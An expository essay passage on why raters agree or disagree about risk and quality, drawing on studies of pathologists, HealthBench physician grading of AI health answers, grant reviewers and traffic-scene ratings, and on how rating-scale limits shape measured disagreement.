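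It is unsurprising that experienced specialists agreed perfectly at the extremes, because the experts who designed the study had defined the levels of each measurement in practically the same words as the three possible answers. Level 3, for example, meant that the patient "shows significant disease activity, requiring clinical action", so a patient with five 3s has significant disease activity almost by definition. The survey also coloured the measurements by severity, as a reminder. The one specialist who called a patient with two 3s and three 2s "stable" may have clicked the wrong button.

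The disagreement in the middle is harder to explain away, although the tool's main rule does not reflect it. Under that rule, any patient with a 3 for the hormone or the tumour now counts as having significant disease activity. For each of the two most disputed patients in the table, 11 of the 21 specialists judged the disease activity to be significant.

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 American pathologists each diagnosed 60 biopsies from a set of 240, with one slide for each biopsy. They could choose between benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (a growth confined to the milk ducts, which can precede invasive cancer), and invasive cancer. These are diagnoses, but women with atypia or DCIS have a higher risk of invasive cancer later, so the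 order of the categories is roughly an order of risk. Real tissue doesn't come labelled with the correct diagnosis, so a panel of three well-known experts had already settled on a reference diagnosis for every slide. The table gives the percentage of readings that fell into each category. Its last column gives the percentage of the experts' own first readings, made separately, that matched the diagnosis they later settled on.

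| Reference diagnosis | Read as benign | Read as atypia | Read as DCIS | Read as invasive | Experts' first readings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 91 |
| Atypia | 35 | 48 | 17 | under 1 | 80 |
| DCIS | 6 | 7 | 84 | 3 | 97 |
| Invasive cancer | under 1 | 0 | 3 | 96 | 97 |

The pathologists did best on invasive cancer, where 96 per cent of readings matched the panel's, and worst on atypia, where fewer than half did. Even the experts had the most trouble with atypia. DCIS also lies between the extremes, but the pathologists recognised it almost as reliably as benign tissue. The drop is therefore specific to atypia, and pooling the two middle categories would have hidden this.

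These percentages measure agreement with the panel, not agreement among the pathologists. If all the pathologists had misread the same half of the atypia slides in the same way, they would have scored about 50 per cent while agreeing perfectly with one another. Elmore and colleagues published the votes for one example slide in each category, and these show that the pathologists did disagree with one another. On the atypia slide, 9 of the 27 pathologists chose benign, 13 chose atypia and 5 chose DCIS, so only 35 per cent of pairs agreed. On the invasive slide, 28 of 29 chose invasive cancer, and 93 per cent of pairs agreed. The category averages can mislead about individual slides, though. On the slide the panel considered benign, the votes were 19, 6 and 2, so only 53 per cent of pairs agreed.

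Pathologists would disagree less than this in ordinary practice. Atypia made up 30 per cent of the test slides but makes up only 4 to 10 per cent of real biopsies. Pathologists at work can also look at more slides or ask a colleague, and they often seem to know when they should. In the test, their readings matched the panel's 81 per cent of the time when they rated a slide as fairly easy, and 62 per cent when they rated it as difficult.

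### Good answers, bad answers and missing information

By far the largest of these studies uses HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI systems answer questions about health. Physicians read a conversation with an AI's answer and decide whether the answer meets a written criterion about, for example, referring emergencies, hedging, or asking the user for more context. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians across 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. The physicians judged the quality of answers, not risk, although a bad answer about health can be dangerous.

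The physicians split on 22.5 per cent of the cases. To test whether this depended on the quality of the answers, Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of judgements that came out as "met". The physicians split on only 1.9 per cent of cases where that share was above 94 per cent, and on 38.5 per cent where it was below 50 per cent. A curve fitted to all the cases was an upside-down U, and Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones.

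The first part of that conclusion is well supported, but the second part, about clearly bad answers, is weaker. The group below 50 per cent has a high split rate, but it ranges from hopeless answers to answers that were judged favourably almost half the time, so the claim about clearly bad answers depends on the fitted curve. Part of the curve's shape is an arithmetic effect, because the same judgements determine both the quality score and the splits. When Borgohain and Mariathas left each case's own judgements out of its quality score, the relationship remained, but it explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in whether physicians split.

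A rough calculation also suggests that a second physician is much more likely to agree that an answer meets a criterion than that it doesn't. Physicians marked 77 per cent of all criteria as met, and 94.1 per cent of cases had exactly two graders. If every case had two, both would have said "met" in about 66 per cent of cases and "not met" in about 12 per cent. When one physician judged that an answer met the criterion, the other would therefore have agreed about 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 51 per cent when the first judged that it didn't. Both rates are higher than the 77 and 23 per cent expected by chance.

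Borgohain and Mariathas also broke down the variance in the judgements. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 per cent, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Differences in the physicians' leniency, known as level noise, accounted for 2.4 per cent. They attribute the remaining 81.8 per cent to pattern noise, meaning that physicians react differently to particular cases, and occasion noise, meaning that the same physician might answer differently on another day.

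The 81.8 per cent figure overstates the noise, because the statistical model has no term for the case itself. If two physicians both fail one answer and both pass another on the same criterion, they agree, but the difference between the two answers still counts towards that figure. The split rate can correct for this. Pairs of physicians split on 22.5 per cent of cases, so the variance within cases is about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. That is 62 per cent, or about 60 per cent after excluding differences in physicians' leniency. So roughly 60 of the 81.8 percentage points reflect disagreement about particular cases, and roughly 22 reflect agreement that some answers are better than others.

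Sixty per cent is still a lot, and it is hard to predict which cases it will come from. The criterion explains between 3.6 and 6.9 per cent of the variation in whether physicians split, depending on the method. Medical specialty made almost no difference, and Borgohain and Mariathas found no reliable difference in any of the 300 possible pairs of specialties. They then tried to predict splits from simple features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. These predictions scored 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Predictions from a numerical representation of the full text, which captures much of its meaning, were no better than guessing. Borgohain and Mariathas contrast this with work by Raghu and colleagues on photographs of the retina, where a similar prediction scored 0.78.

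Missing information did make a clear difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained, and those labels covered 8,526 cases.

| Kind of uncertainty in the question | Cases | Cases that split physicians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

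Missing context or ambiguous wording made the odds of a split about two and a half times as high. Real medical uncertainty, where even a full account of the patient would not settle the matter, made no detectable difference. Another set of labels gave a similar result. Physicians split on 35.3 per cent of cases where the question lacked enough context and 25.8 per cent where it had enough.

A scenario can be in the middle because nobody knows how it will turn out, or because it isn't clear what is happening in it. In HealthBench, only the unclear scenarios divided physicians more than usual. That may not hold for ratings of risk, because two physicians can agree that a response correctly describes a medical question as unsettled and still disagree widely about how dangerous the patient's symptoms are. The labels also explain only 3.4 per cent of the variation in how much physicians disagreed,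 so most of it must have other causes.

Most cases had only two graders, which limits the data more than the total of 60,896 judgements might suggest. Two graders can only agree or split evenly. If nine out of ten physicians would pass an answer, a random pair will still split on it 18 per cent of the time, and the case will then look the same as one that would divide the profession in half.

### Serious cases that are not obvious

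In a small study of thyroid cancer, trainees agreed least on the most serious cases. After removing the thyroid, doctors sometimes give radioactive iodine to destroy any remaining cancer. *Pilot Study of a Web-based Decision Tool* (Baxi, Kurtzman and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 19 past patients, of whom five had a low risk of the cancer returning, seven an intermediate risk and seven a high one. Two experts decided whether each patient should get the iodine. Ten trainees made the same decision with an online tool, which turned their answers to a few questions about the records into a "yes", a "no" or a "consider". These were decisions about treatment, though they depend heavily on risk.

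The two experts agreed on all five low-risk patients, four of the seven intermediate ones and six of the seven high-risk ones, which is the expected pattern. The ten trainees were unanimous on all five low-risk patients, two of the intermediate ones and only one of the high-risk ones.

As a group, the trainees matched the experts only on the low-risk patients. Counting only patients on whom the experts agreed, the paper's abstract gives the trainees' agreement with them as 100 per cent for low-risk cases, 25 per cent for intermediate ones and 0 per cent for high-risk ones. But the 25 per cent is one patient out of four, and for that patient both experts said "yes" while all ten trainees arrived at "consider", so the trainees agreed with one another but not with the experts.

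The comparison between the experts and the trainees is somewhat unfair because ten people are unanimous much less often than two. If each person independently gives the usual answer 90 per cent of the time, two people will both give it 81 per cent of the time, but ten will all give it only 35 per cent of the time. The trainees also had a third answer to choose from. Neither point explains why the same ten people were unanimous on every low-risk patient and on almost no high-risk patient, but each group had so few patients that this difference could be partly luck.

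Baxi and colleagues traced the splits to particular questions in the tool. Whenever the trainees were divided between "yes" and "consider", they disagreed about whether the tumour had visibly grown out of the thyroid. In some records the surgeon described growth like this, but the pathologist's report did not confirm it. These patients had a high risk of recurrence, but the deciding fact was unclear from their records.

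One of the biopsies in the study by Elmore and colleagues had a similar problem. It counted as invasive cancer, the category with the best agreement in the study, but the slide contained mostly DCIS, with one tiny spot where the cancer had begun to spread. Two of the three experts missed the spot at first.

The same distinction applies to topics that sound dangerous. In HealthBench, physicians split on 25.8 per cent of the cases about emergency referrals, slightly more than average. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated AI answers about mental health and disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about ADHD. These results are compatible with the idea that people agree about extreme danger, because the topic of a conversation doesn't determine how dangerous a particular answer is. Almost anyone would call it dangerous if a chatbot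 encouraged a suicidal user. But if a chatbot gave a distressed user a helpline number and then changed the subject, some clinicians might find that cautious and others negligent.

Clinicians sometimes agree about suicide, too. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a detailed scoring guide to rate how safely chatbots handled simulated conversations about suicide risk, and their ratings were generally consistent with one another. The psychiatrists who disagreed also had a scoring guide, so a guide alone is evidently not enough to produce agreement. The studies used different conversations and questions, either of which could explain the difference in agreement.

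Raters agree about many extreme scenarios, provided that "extreme" means the danger or safety is plain to see. Pathologists rarely disagree about a slide full of invasive cancer, and drivers of all temperaments recognise some scenes as high risk. Agreement is less reliable for serious cases with unclear records and for scenarios that seem extreme only because they belong to a frightening category. Raters can also agree about moderate cases. For example, 17 of 21 specialists gave the same answer for a patient who was moderately ill in every way.

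If researchers call a scenario obvious because raters agreed about it, then the claim that raters agree about obvious scenarios is circular. A proper test needs another way to identify obvious scenarios. Elmore and colleagues used a separate panel, and Wu and colleagues calculated how close each scene came to a collision. The near-crash that everyone rated as extremely risky was 0.57 seconds from an impact, while the scene that divided the viewers never came closer than 3.74 seconds.

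## How much of the pattern comes from the rating scale?

If a scene's average rating is 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, every rater gave it a 10, because nobody could go higher to make up for a lower answer. An average of 5 could mean that every rater gave a 5, or that half gave a 0 and half a 10. Some of the agreement at the ends of a scale is therefore due to arithmetic, and would appear even if people's opinions differed as much about a child running into the road as about a pedestrian at the kerb.

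### The room to disagree

A formula known as the Bhatia–Davis inequality gives the limit:

variance ≤ (top of scale − mean) × (mean − bottom of scale)

For any rating *x* on the scale, (top − *x*) × (*x* − bottom) can't be negative, so its average over all the raters can't be negative either. That average equals (top − mean) × (mean − bottom) minus the variance, so the variance can't exceed the limit of (top − mean) × (mean − bottom).

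On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings with a mean of 1 can have a variance of at most 9 × 1 = 9, so their standard deviation can be at most 3. The maximum standard deviation is 5 at a mean of 5 and 1.7 at a mean of 9.7.

Those figures are for large groups. In *Sidelining the mean*, Mestdagh (2017) works out the exact limit for small ones. If two ratings are not at either end of the scale, moving the higher one up and the lower one down by the same amount raises the variance without changing the mean. Once repeated moves leave at most one rating away from the ends, the group is as divided as its mean allows. In the invented table, the six ratings of the empty road add up to 3, so the most divided version possible is five 0s and one 3, with a standard deviation of 1.22. The cyclist's ratings add up to 30, so the most divided version is three 0s and three 10s, with a standard deviation of 5.48.

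With yes-or-no labels, the share of raters who say "unsafe" completely determines how much they disagree. If "unsafe" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0, and a share *p* of the raters say "unsafe", the mean is *p* and the variance in a large group is *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 when the raters split in half and about 0.05 when 95 per cent of them say "unsafe". Every answer is at one end of the scale, so the variance is always the largest that the mean allows.

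The largest possible standard deviation hardly varies when the averages are close together. Most of de Winter and colleagues' dashcam photographs have averages between about 24 and 41 out of 100, so their largest possible standard deviations are between 43 and 49.

### Strong and weak grant proposals

Means differed more in an experiment on grant reviewing. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, had 605 experienced reviewers score short summaries of invented research proposals on the US National Institutes of Health scale, which runs from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). Every reviewer read a summary of an outstanding proposal with no weaknesses and one other summary, chosen at random, that described a risky scientific approach, a risky investigator or both. The reviewers were judging quality, but the arithmetic is the same for risk.

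| Summary | Mean | Standard deviation | Largest possible | Share of the largest possible | Gave the most common score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weaknesses | 1.95 | 0.93 | 2.59 | 36% | 54.9% |
| Risky investigator | 2.78 | 1.00 | 3.33 | 30% | 38.7% |
| Risky approach | 3.49 | 1.35 | 3.70 | 36% | 30.2% |
| Both | 4.03 | 1.35 | 3.88 | 35% | 29.4% |

In one study, the standard deviation of reviewers' scores was 45 per cent higher for the proposal with both risks than for the one with none. The largest possible standard deviation was 50 per cent higher, so the greater room for scores to vary could account for the whole increase. Schmaling and Gallo, who ran the study, conclude instead that reviewers are less consistent about proposals with weaknesses, and suggest training them to score more alike.

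For some scores, the correction reverses the result. Reviewers also rated the investigator separately, and the standard deviation of those ratings rose from 0.96 for the proposal with no weaknesses to 1.35 for the one with both risks, but fell from 47 to 34 per cent of its largest possible value.

Schmaling and Gallo also report an intraclass correlation of 0.61 for the strong proposal and between 0.26 and 0.28 for the others. These figures are hard to interpret as agreement between reviewers. Each reviewer gave the strong proposal six scores, one overall and five for separate criteria. Differences between the averages of those six scores account for less than a tenth of the variance, so the 0.61 probably measures how similar each reviewer's own six scores were. If so, a high value means that some reviewers were generous throughout and others strict throughout.

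### Circular evidence

Researchers create a separate problem when they use the same ratings to decide which scenes are extreme and to measure how far raters agree about them. Suppose two people rate thousands of traffic scenes by picking whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random. Among the scenes whose two ratings average 5, the ratings are 5.5 points apart on average. Among the scenes that average 1, they are only 1.3 points apart, and among those that average 0 they are identical. A graph of these random ratings would show agreement about "clearly safe" and "clearly dangerous" scenes and disagreement in between.

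The HealthBench study had the same problem. Leaving each case's own judgements out of its quality score cut the explained variation from 8.3 to 3.0 per cent. Borgohain and Mariathas caution that some of the artefact may remain, because cases built on the same question still share a pool of AI answers.

Researchers can also introduce circularity when they clean their data. He and colleagues dropped a person's ratings of a motorway event if they correlated at less than 0.3 with the average ratings of the event's successive clips. This is a sensible way to catch inattentive raters without penalising strict or lenient ones, but it also removes ratings from attentive people who found a different moment frightening. The participants who passed the earlier checks each had 84 clips to rate, or about 182,000 ratings in all. The screening seems to have removed roughly 22 per cent of these ratings for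 correlating too weakly with the average, so any measure of agreement on the rest will be too high.

The simplest way to avoid circular sorting is to sort the scenes without using ratings from the people whose agreement is being measured. If a third person also rates the scenes at random, and the researcher sorts them by that person's answers, the first two people's ratings are 3.6 points apart on average in every group, so the false pattern disappears. But one person's rating is a poor measure of how dangerous a scene is, so sorting by it would blur a real pattern too. With hundreds of ratings per scene, as in the dashcam study, a researcher can use half of the raters to sort the scenes and the other half to measure the spread.

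Another remedy is to sort the scenes by something other than ratings. He and colleagues scripted their motorway events in advance, with cars that braked at 2, 5 or 8 metres per second squared and starting gaps of 5, 15 or 25 metres. The gap would be a much better choice for sorting than braking force, because it affected the ratings far more. In the three types of event that varied both, the effect size (η², which runs from 0 for no effect to 1) was 0.136 to 0.321 for the gap and 0.002 to 0.006 for braking force. Sorting by braking force would put scenes that people found about equally risky into different groups, and agreement might look the same across the groups for that reason alone.

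Neither remedy removes the limit on the variance. If a scene is so dangerous that almost everyone rates it near 10, the ratings will be close together no matter how the researcher chose the scene.

### Correcting for the limit

Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues, in *Sidelining the Mean*, the article that Mestdagh's proof accompanies, propose dividing the spread by the largest value it could have at the observed mean. They call the result the relative variability index:

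relative variability = observed spread ÷ largest possible spread at that mean

The grant table uses this calculation. They tried it on 942,225 ratings of 2,019 films, from one to five stars. The standard deviation of a film's ratings correlated at 0.55 with the largest standard deviation possible at that film's mean, and a graph of spread against mean formed an upside-down U. After the correction, the correlation was −0.16, so most of the U shape in the film ratings came from the scale.

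The correction can overturn a finding. Mestdagh and colleagues re-examined the daily mood ratings of 34 patients with borderline personality disorder and 30 healthy people. The patients' negative emotions had a higher standard deviation, as the usual description of the disorder would suggest. But the standard deviation depended heavily on the mean, since a person who reports almost no negative emotion has little room to vary. The relative index, which corrects for this, gave no evidence that the patients were more variable.

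Near the ends of a scale, however, the index can make small differences look large. The child running into the road got four 10s and two 9s. The only other six whole-number ratings with the same mean are five 10s and an 8, so the raters agreed as closely as that mean allows. Yet the scene's relative variability is 0.63, higher than the 0.54 for the pedestrian at the kerb, whose ratings ran from 2 to 9. If every rating is at the same end of the scale, the index is 0 ÷ 0. Mestdagh and colleagues leave such cases out, which discards the clearest examples of agreement.

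For the rest, they recommend weighting each case by the square of its largest possible spread. The pedestrian would then count about 38 times as much as the child. The agreement index *a*_wg makes the same kind of correction but uses a cut-off instead of weights. According to O'Neill, it can't be interpreted if the mean is more extreme than it would be if one rater chose one end of the scale and everyone else chose the other. On a scale from 0 to 10, this rules out means below 1.67 or above 8.33 with six raters, but only those below 0.1 or above 9.9 with 100 raters.

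The index also assumes that everyone uses the whole scale. In the motorway study by Wu and colleagues, the least worried viewers mostly used the lowest three of the five points, so they had less room to disagree than the formula assumes.

A more ambitious approach is to assume that each rater's answer comes from a hidden scale with no ends. Suppose that people's hidden ratings of a scene average 5, with a standard deviation of 3, and that they round to a whole number and report anything below 0 or above 10 as the nearest end. The reported ratings will have a standard deviation of about 2.8. If another scene's hidden ratings average 14, with the same standard deviation, about 93 per cent of people will report a 10, and the standard deviation of the reported ratings will be only about half a point. People disagree just as much about the second scene, but most of the disagreement is lost because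 the scale stops at 10. Statisticians can use the reported ratings to estimate the hidden mean and spread.

Those estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the hidden distribution, particularly when nearly all the answers are the same. Mestdagh and colleagues applied such a model, with a hidden scale that stretches out the ends of the visible one, to self-esteem ratings from 95 people. The hidden mean and hidden spread correlated at 0.77, but at only −0.03 without three outliers. The researchers prefer their own index because it is simpler and keeps the ordinary average, but they recommend a hidden-scale model for a scale with only three points.

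### Disagreement that the scale does not explain

The limit leaves room for raters to disagree in the middle of the scale, but they can still agree there. In the invented table, dense slow traffic has nearly the same mean as the pedestrian and the cyclist, and so nearly the same room for disagreement, but its relative variability is only 0.10.

In a study by van der Lely and colleagues, specialists rated acromegaly patients as "stable", "mild" or "significant". These ratings can be scored as 0, 1 and 2, which is crude but good enough for a comparison. The patient who was moderately ill in every respect had a mean score of 1.10, and the spread was 43 per cent of the largest possible. The patient with a very high hormone level and few other problems had a mean of 1.43, which leaves slightly less room for spread, but the spread was 73 per cent of the largest possible. The scale can't explain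 why the specialists disagreed more about the second patient.

The corrected figure also needs care, because a single vote, possibly a mistaken click, can push it to its maximum. In the same set of votes, 20 of the 21 specialists put one patient in the "significant" category and the other specialist chose "stable". The ordinary standard deviation is 0.44, the same as for the moderately ill patient. But the relative figure is 100 per cent, the highest value the index can take, because all the votes were at one end of the scale or the other.

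Corrected figures help explain why people disagree, but uncorrected figures are more useful to someone who only needs a label. If 98 per cent of raters call a clip unsafe, a second opinion will rarely change the label, whether the raters have the same view of the danger or have just reached the end of the scale. In the grant experiment, 54.9 per cent of reviewers gave the strong proposal its most common score, but only 29.4 per cent did so for the proposal with both risks. The weaker proposal's score therefore depends more on who reads it, even if the scale accounts for the difference in agreement.

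Forced agreement is much less useful for ranking scenarios that are all near the same end, such as a queue of posts that every moderator rates 10. Grant agencies have this problem with their best proposals. Schmaling and Gallo cite a review of seven earlier studies in which the reliability of reviewers' scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.50, but several of those studies covered only a narrow range of proposals, such as the top 18 per cent. The review also analysed two sets of scores that covered the full range and found reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.64.

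## What makes a scenario divide its raters?

The six invented raters nearly agree about the dense traffic, give scattered ratings for the pedestrian and split into two groups over the cyclist. The scale can't explain these differences, so they must come from the scenes or from how people judge them.

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) distinguish five possible causes of disagreement: error, vague instructions, items that contain too little information, subjective judgement, and the identity of the rater. They draw on 132 publications and interviews with ten people from labelling projects, and argue that these causes can look alike in the finished labels but need different remedies. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) summarises a similar list by Sandri and colleagues, who found that subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement about offensive language.

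Four mechanisms could make one scenario more divisive than another: different cut-offs for what counts as risky, missing information, different weights on the possible harms, and a vague question. "Subjectivity" is too broad a term to be much use for risk ratings because it covers both people who see the same danger but apply different cut-offs and people who worry about different harms. Mistakes also divide raters, but they can happen on any scenario, so they do little to explain why particular scenarios are divisive.

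### Different cut-offs

Suppose that everyone sees exactly the same risk *x* in a scene, on a scale from 0 to 10, but each person calls it unsafe only if *x* is above their own cut-off. If the cut-offs follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, then:

share who say "unsafe" = Φ(*x* − 5)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If *p* is the share of a large group who say "unsafe", the probability that two people picked at random from that group disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*).

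| Risk of the scene (*x*) | Share who say "unsafe" | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.003 |
| 4 | 16% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 6 | 84% | 0.27 |
| 7 | 98% | 0.04 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 0.003 |

So people can agree at both extremes and split in the middle even when they all agree on how dangerous each scene is. The location of the middle depends on the raters' cut-offs. If the instructions told raters to flag anything that might conceivably go wrong, and the average cut-off dropped to 3, a scene at 5 would cause almost no disagreement and a scene at 3 would split the group in half. When cut-offs vary more widely, raters also disagree more about scenes far from the average cut-off. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, disagreement about a scene at 8 rises from 0.003 to 0.12.

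When there are more than two labels, the most disputed scenarios lie near a cut-off between two adjacent labels. Raters can agree almost completely on a scenario in the middle of a category. That may be why most of the acromegaly specialists agreed about the patient who was moderately ill in every respect.

If the model is right, a stricter person flags every scene that a more lenient person flags. R3 and R4 in the invented table break this rule. When a rating of 6 or more counts as "unsafe", R3 flags the dense traffic but not the pedestrian or the cyclist, and R4 does the opposite. No choice of cut-offs could produce both sets of labels if the two people saw the same risks.

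Some evidence suggests that people carry a cut-off for what counts as dangerous from one task to another. In *Late detection of hazards in traffic*, Romero Medina (2016) gave drivers two tests. In one, they pressed the space bar when they noticed a hazard in a traffic video. In the other, they judged whether sequences contained danger. The drivers who pressed late in the first test also reported danger less often in the second, which suggests that they needed more evidence before calling something dangerous, not that they were worse at seeing it. But cut-offs can change. In Song and Wolfe's reanalysis of brief road clips, they rose when hazards became rare.

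The clearest case of a shared order is *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a test of how language models treat disabled people. Four people with expertise in accessibility or in probing AI systems for failures rated how harmful 175 prompts were, from 1 to 5. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the twelve categories of harm almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

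That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because each category average covers 10 to 32 prompts and could hide a lot of disagreement about individual ones. For individual prompts, Krippendorff's alpha for harmfulness was 0.63. The disagreement could come from raters scoring at different levels, ordering the prompts differently, or both.

Pairs of these raters also labelled 525 of the models' answers as harmful or safe, and disagreed about 143 of them. When one rater called an answer harmful, the other agreed about 48 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent when one called it safe. Different cut-offs for harm could produce this, because a strict rater would call many answers harmful that a lenient one would call safe. If so, the same person in each pair should have called nearly all the disputed answers harmful. If each rater in a pair did so about equally often, their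 disagreements would need another explanation.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, make a similar case for HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 online posts. Three people labelled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech. In the test portion, raters disagreed on 950 posts. In 405 of these (42.6 per cent), everyone chose either "offensive" or "hate speech", so they disagreed only about how bad the post was. Random labelling would have produced this pattern in 25 per cent of the disputed posts. Raters disagreed most often on posts in the offensive category, which lies between the other two. They split on 67.9 per cent of these posts, compared with 50.5 per cent of hate speech posts and 35.5 per cent of normal posts.

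The raters also highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58 per cent of cases where two raters split between "offensive" and "hate speech", both had highlighted at least half of the words that either had highlighted, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. Pairs who chose the same label overlapped no more than that. Careless reading is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disputes.

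It doesn't show that cut-offs caused the disagreements, though. Two people can highlight the same slur but lack the information to tell whether it is an attack or a joke between friends, so each reads it differently. In more than half of the disputed posts, at least one person saw nothing wrong, so the boundary between hateful and offensive can't explain all the disagreement. As Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, three labels per post are too few to distinguish a real difference in cut-offs from one person's mistake.

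### What strictness alone cannot explain

Differences in strictness alone don't explain why people split on one scene and agree on another. The six invented raters have average ratings of 3.4, 4.0, 4.8, 5.6, 6.4 and 7.0 over the five scenes, with a standard deviation of 1.4. If the raters differed only in strictness, each would add or subtract the same amount on every scene, and every scene would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, perhaps a little less near the ends of the scale. But the scenes' standard deviations range from about 0.5 to 3.7. The dense traffic scene is in the middle of the scale, so R6 had room to rate it higher than R1 by the usual amount, but rated it only one point higher.

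With safe/unsafe labels, differences in strictness produce more disagreement about some scenes than others, as the model above shows. But in that model disagreement depends only on *x*, so two scenes that everyone sees as equally risky must split the raters equally.

Real raters differ in more than strictness. The HealthBench physicians often split, although level noise, the difference in their average strictness, was very small. In the dashcam study, individuals' ratings matched the crowd's too loosely for strictness to explain the gap. The participants must have reacted differently to particular photographs, though haste may have caused some of those differences.

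### Filling in what the scene leaves out

A photograph of a pedestrian at the kerb doesn't show how fast the car is going, whether the pedestrian has seen it, or what happens next. Raters have to guess these facts, and if their guesses differ, they are in effect rating different scenes. If this explains their disagreement, they should agree more when a scene shows more, and disagree most when the danger depends heavily on a missing fact.

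Song and Wolfe (2026), in *When do real road hazards become predictable*, measured how drivers' guesses converge as a hazard develops. They took 174 dashcam videos, each containing a collision or near-collision, and cut four excerpts of about a third of a second from each. The excerpts came from two seconds before the first visible sign of the collision, half a second before it, the moment it appeared, and just before the driver in the video reacted. After each excerpt, 24 licensed drivers clicked where they thought a hazard was most likely.

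The average distance between two drivers' clicks shrank at every step, most of all between two seconds and half a second before the first visible sign of the collision. The clicks also became more accurate, so the drivers had started to converge on the right place before that sign appeared.

Part of the convergence may come from the order of the excerpts. The drivers saw them in four blocks, starting with the earliest, so by the last block they had already seen three glimpses of each video. Every video also contained a hazard, so nobody had to decide whether there was one. Two drivers could click on the same van and still disagree about how risky it was. The experiment shows that people imagine different hazards when a scene reveals little, but not how much this contributes to the spread in risk ratings.

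Script theory is one explanation for the different guesses. *Investigating Contextual Variations in Explaining Plausible Narratives of Social Intention in Driving* (Oh, 2026), a bachelor's thesis based on a literature survey, applies the theory to traffic. A script is a sequence of events that a person expects in a familiar situation. External scripts are the rules and physical limits that all road users know, such as traffic lights, lane markings and rights of way. Internal scripts are an individual driver's expectations, which depend on experience and driving style. For example, when a car hesitates at a junction, a defensive driver may see caution where an aggressive driver sees incompetence.

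At a red light, the external script leaves little to interpret, but it is much weaker when a pedestrian stands at the kerb near a crossing with no lights. The pedestrian might be waiting for a gap in the traffic, distracted, or letting the car go first despite having the right of way. The picture fits all three explanations, so each driver relies on an internal script. A driver who once had to brake hard for someone stepping out may expect the same again, while one who passes hundreds of waiting pedestrians every day may barely notice this one.

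Small cues can rule out some interpretations of a scene. Oh compares two pedestrians standing still at the edge of an uncontrolled zebra crossing, one looking at a phone and the other at the oncoming traffic. According to the thesis, the driver can infer from the direct gaze that the pedestrian has seen the car, which leaves fewer possible interpretations, while the phone leaves the driver unsure what the pedestrian will do next.

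That seems plausible, but Oh collected no ratings, and more possible stories need not mean more disagreement about risk. Everyone might find the pedestrian with the phone alarming because nobody knows what will happen. The stories would divide raters only if some were more dangerous than others and each rater settled on one instead of considering them all.

### Ambiguity and uncertainty

A scenario's outcome can be uncertain without dividing raters, provided they are uncertain in the same way. People can't predict a coin toss, for example, but they agree on the odds.

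Suppose the pedestrian will either wait, which makes the scene a 1, or step out, which makes it a 9. If every rater thinks the two are equally likely and gives the average, they all answer 5. Their ratings have no spread, even though each rater is as unsure as possible about what will happen. Now suppose half the raters are certain the pedestrian will wait and the other half are certain the pedestrian will step out. No rater is uncertain, but half the ratings are 1 and half are 9.

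The first group faces an uncertain scenario and the second an ambiguous one, which competent people can reasonably read in more than one way. The outcome of a dashcam clip isn't uncertain in itself, because it has already happened, but the clip may still be ambiguous to people who can't see that outcome. The HealthBench physicians also fit this distinction, as Borgohain and Mariathas found them more divided when context was missing but not when the medicine itself was unsettled.

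Asking raters how confident they are is therefore a poor way to find ambiguous scenarios. In the example above, the raters who agree have no confidence in the outcome, while those who split are completely confident. We also can't use Song and Wolfe's clicks to separate ambiguity from uncertainty, because a hazard becomes both clearer and more certain as it approaches.

People can also disagree about a scenario that is uncertain but not ambiguous. Two people offered a coin toss for a month's salary will agree that the chance of losing is one half, but one of them may still find the bet far too risky.

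### Different weights

The disagreement about the bet is about how much the loss matters. To see which traffic scenes would divide raters in the same way, suppose that they agree on scores from 0 to 10 for the chance and the harm of an accident, and then take a weighted average, where *w* is the weight on harm:

rating = *w* × harm + (1 − *w*) × chance

The scores below are invented. One rater gives harm a weight of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2.

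| Scene | Chance | Harm | Rating with *w* = 0.8 | Rating with *w* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Child running into the road | 9 | 10 | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| Reversing in a crowded car park | 8 | 2 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Cyclist passing a parked lorry | 2 | 9 | 7.6 | 3.4 |

The gap between two raters is the difference between their weights multiplied by the difference between harm and chance. They agree when an accident is both likely and grave, or neither, and disagree when it is likely but minor, or grave but unlikely. They also rank the car park and the cyclist in opposite orders, which different cut-offs could not cause. Similarly, the acromegaly specialists disagreed most about patients with some bad measurements and some good ones.

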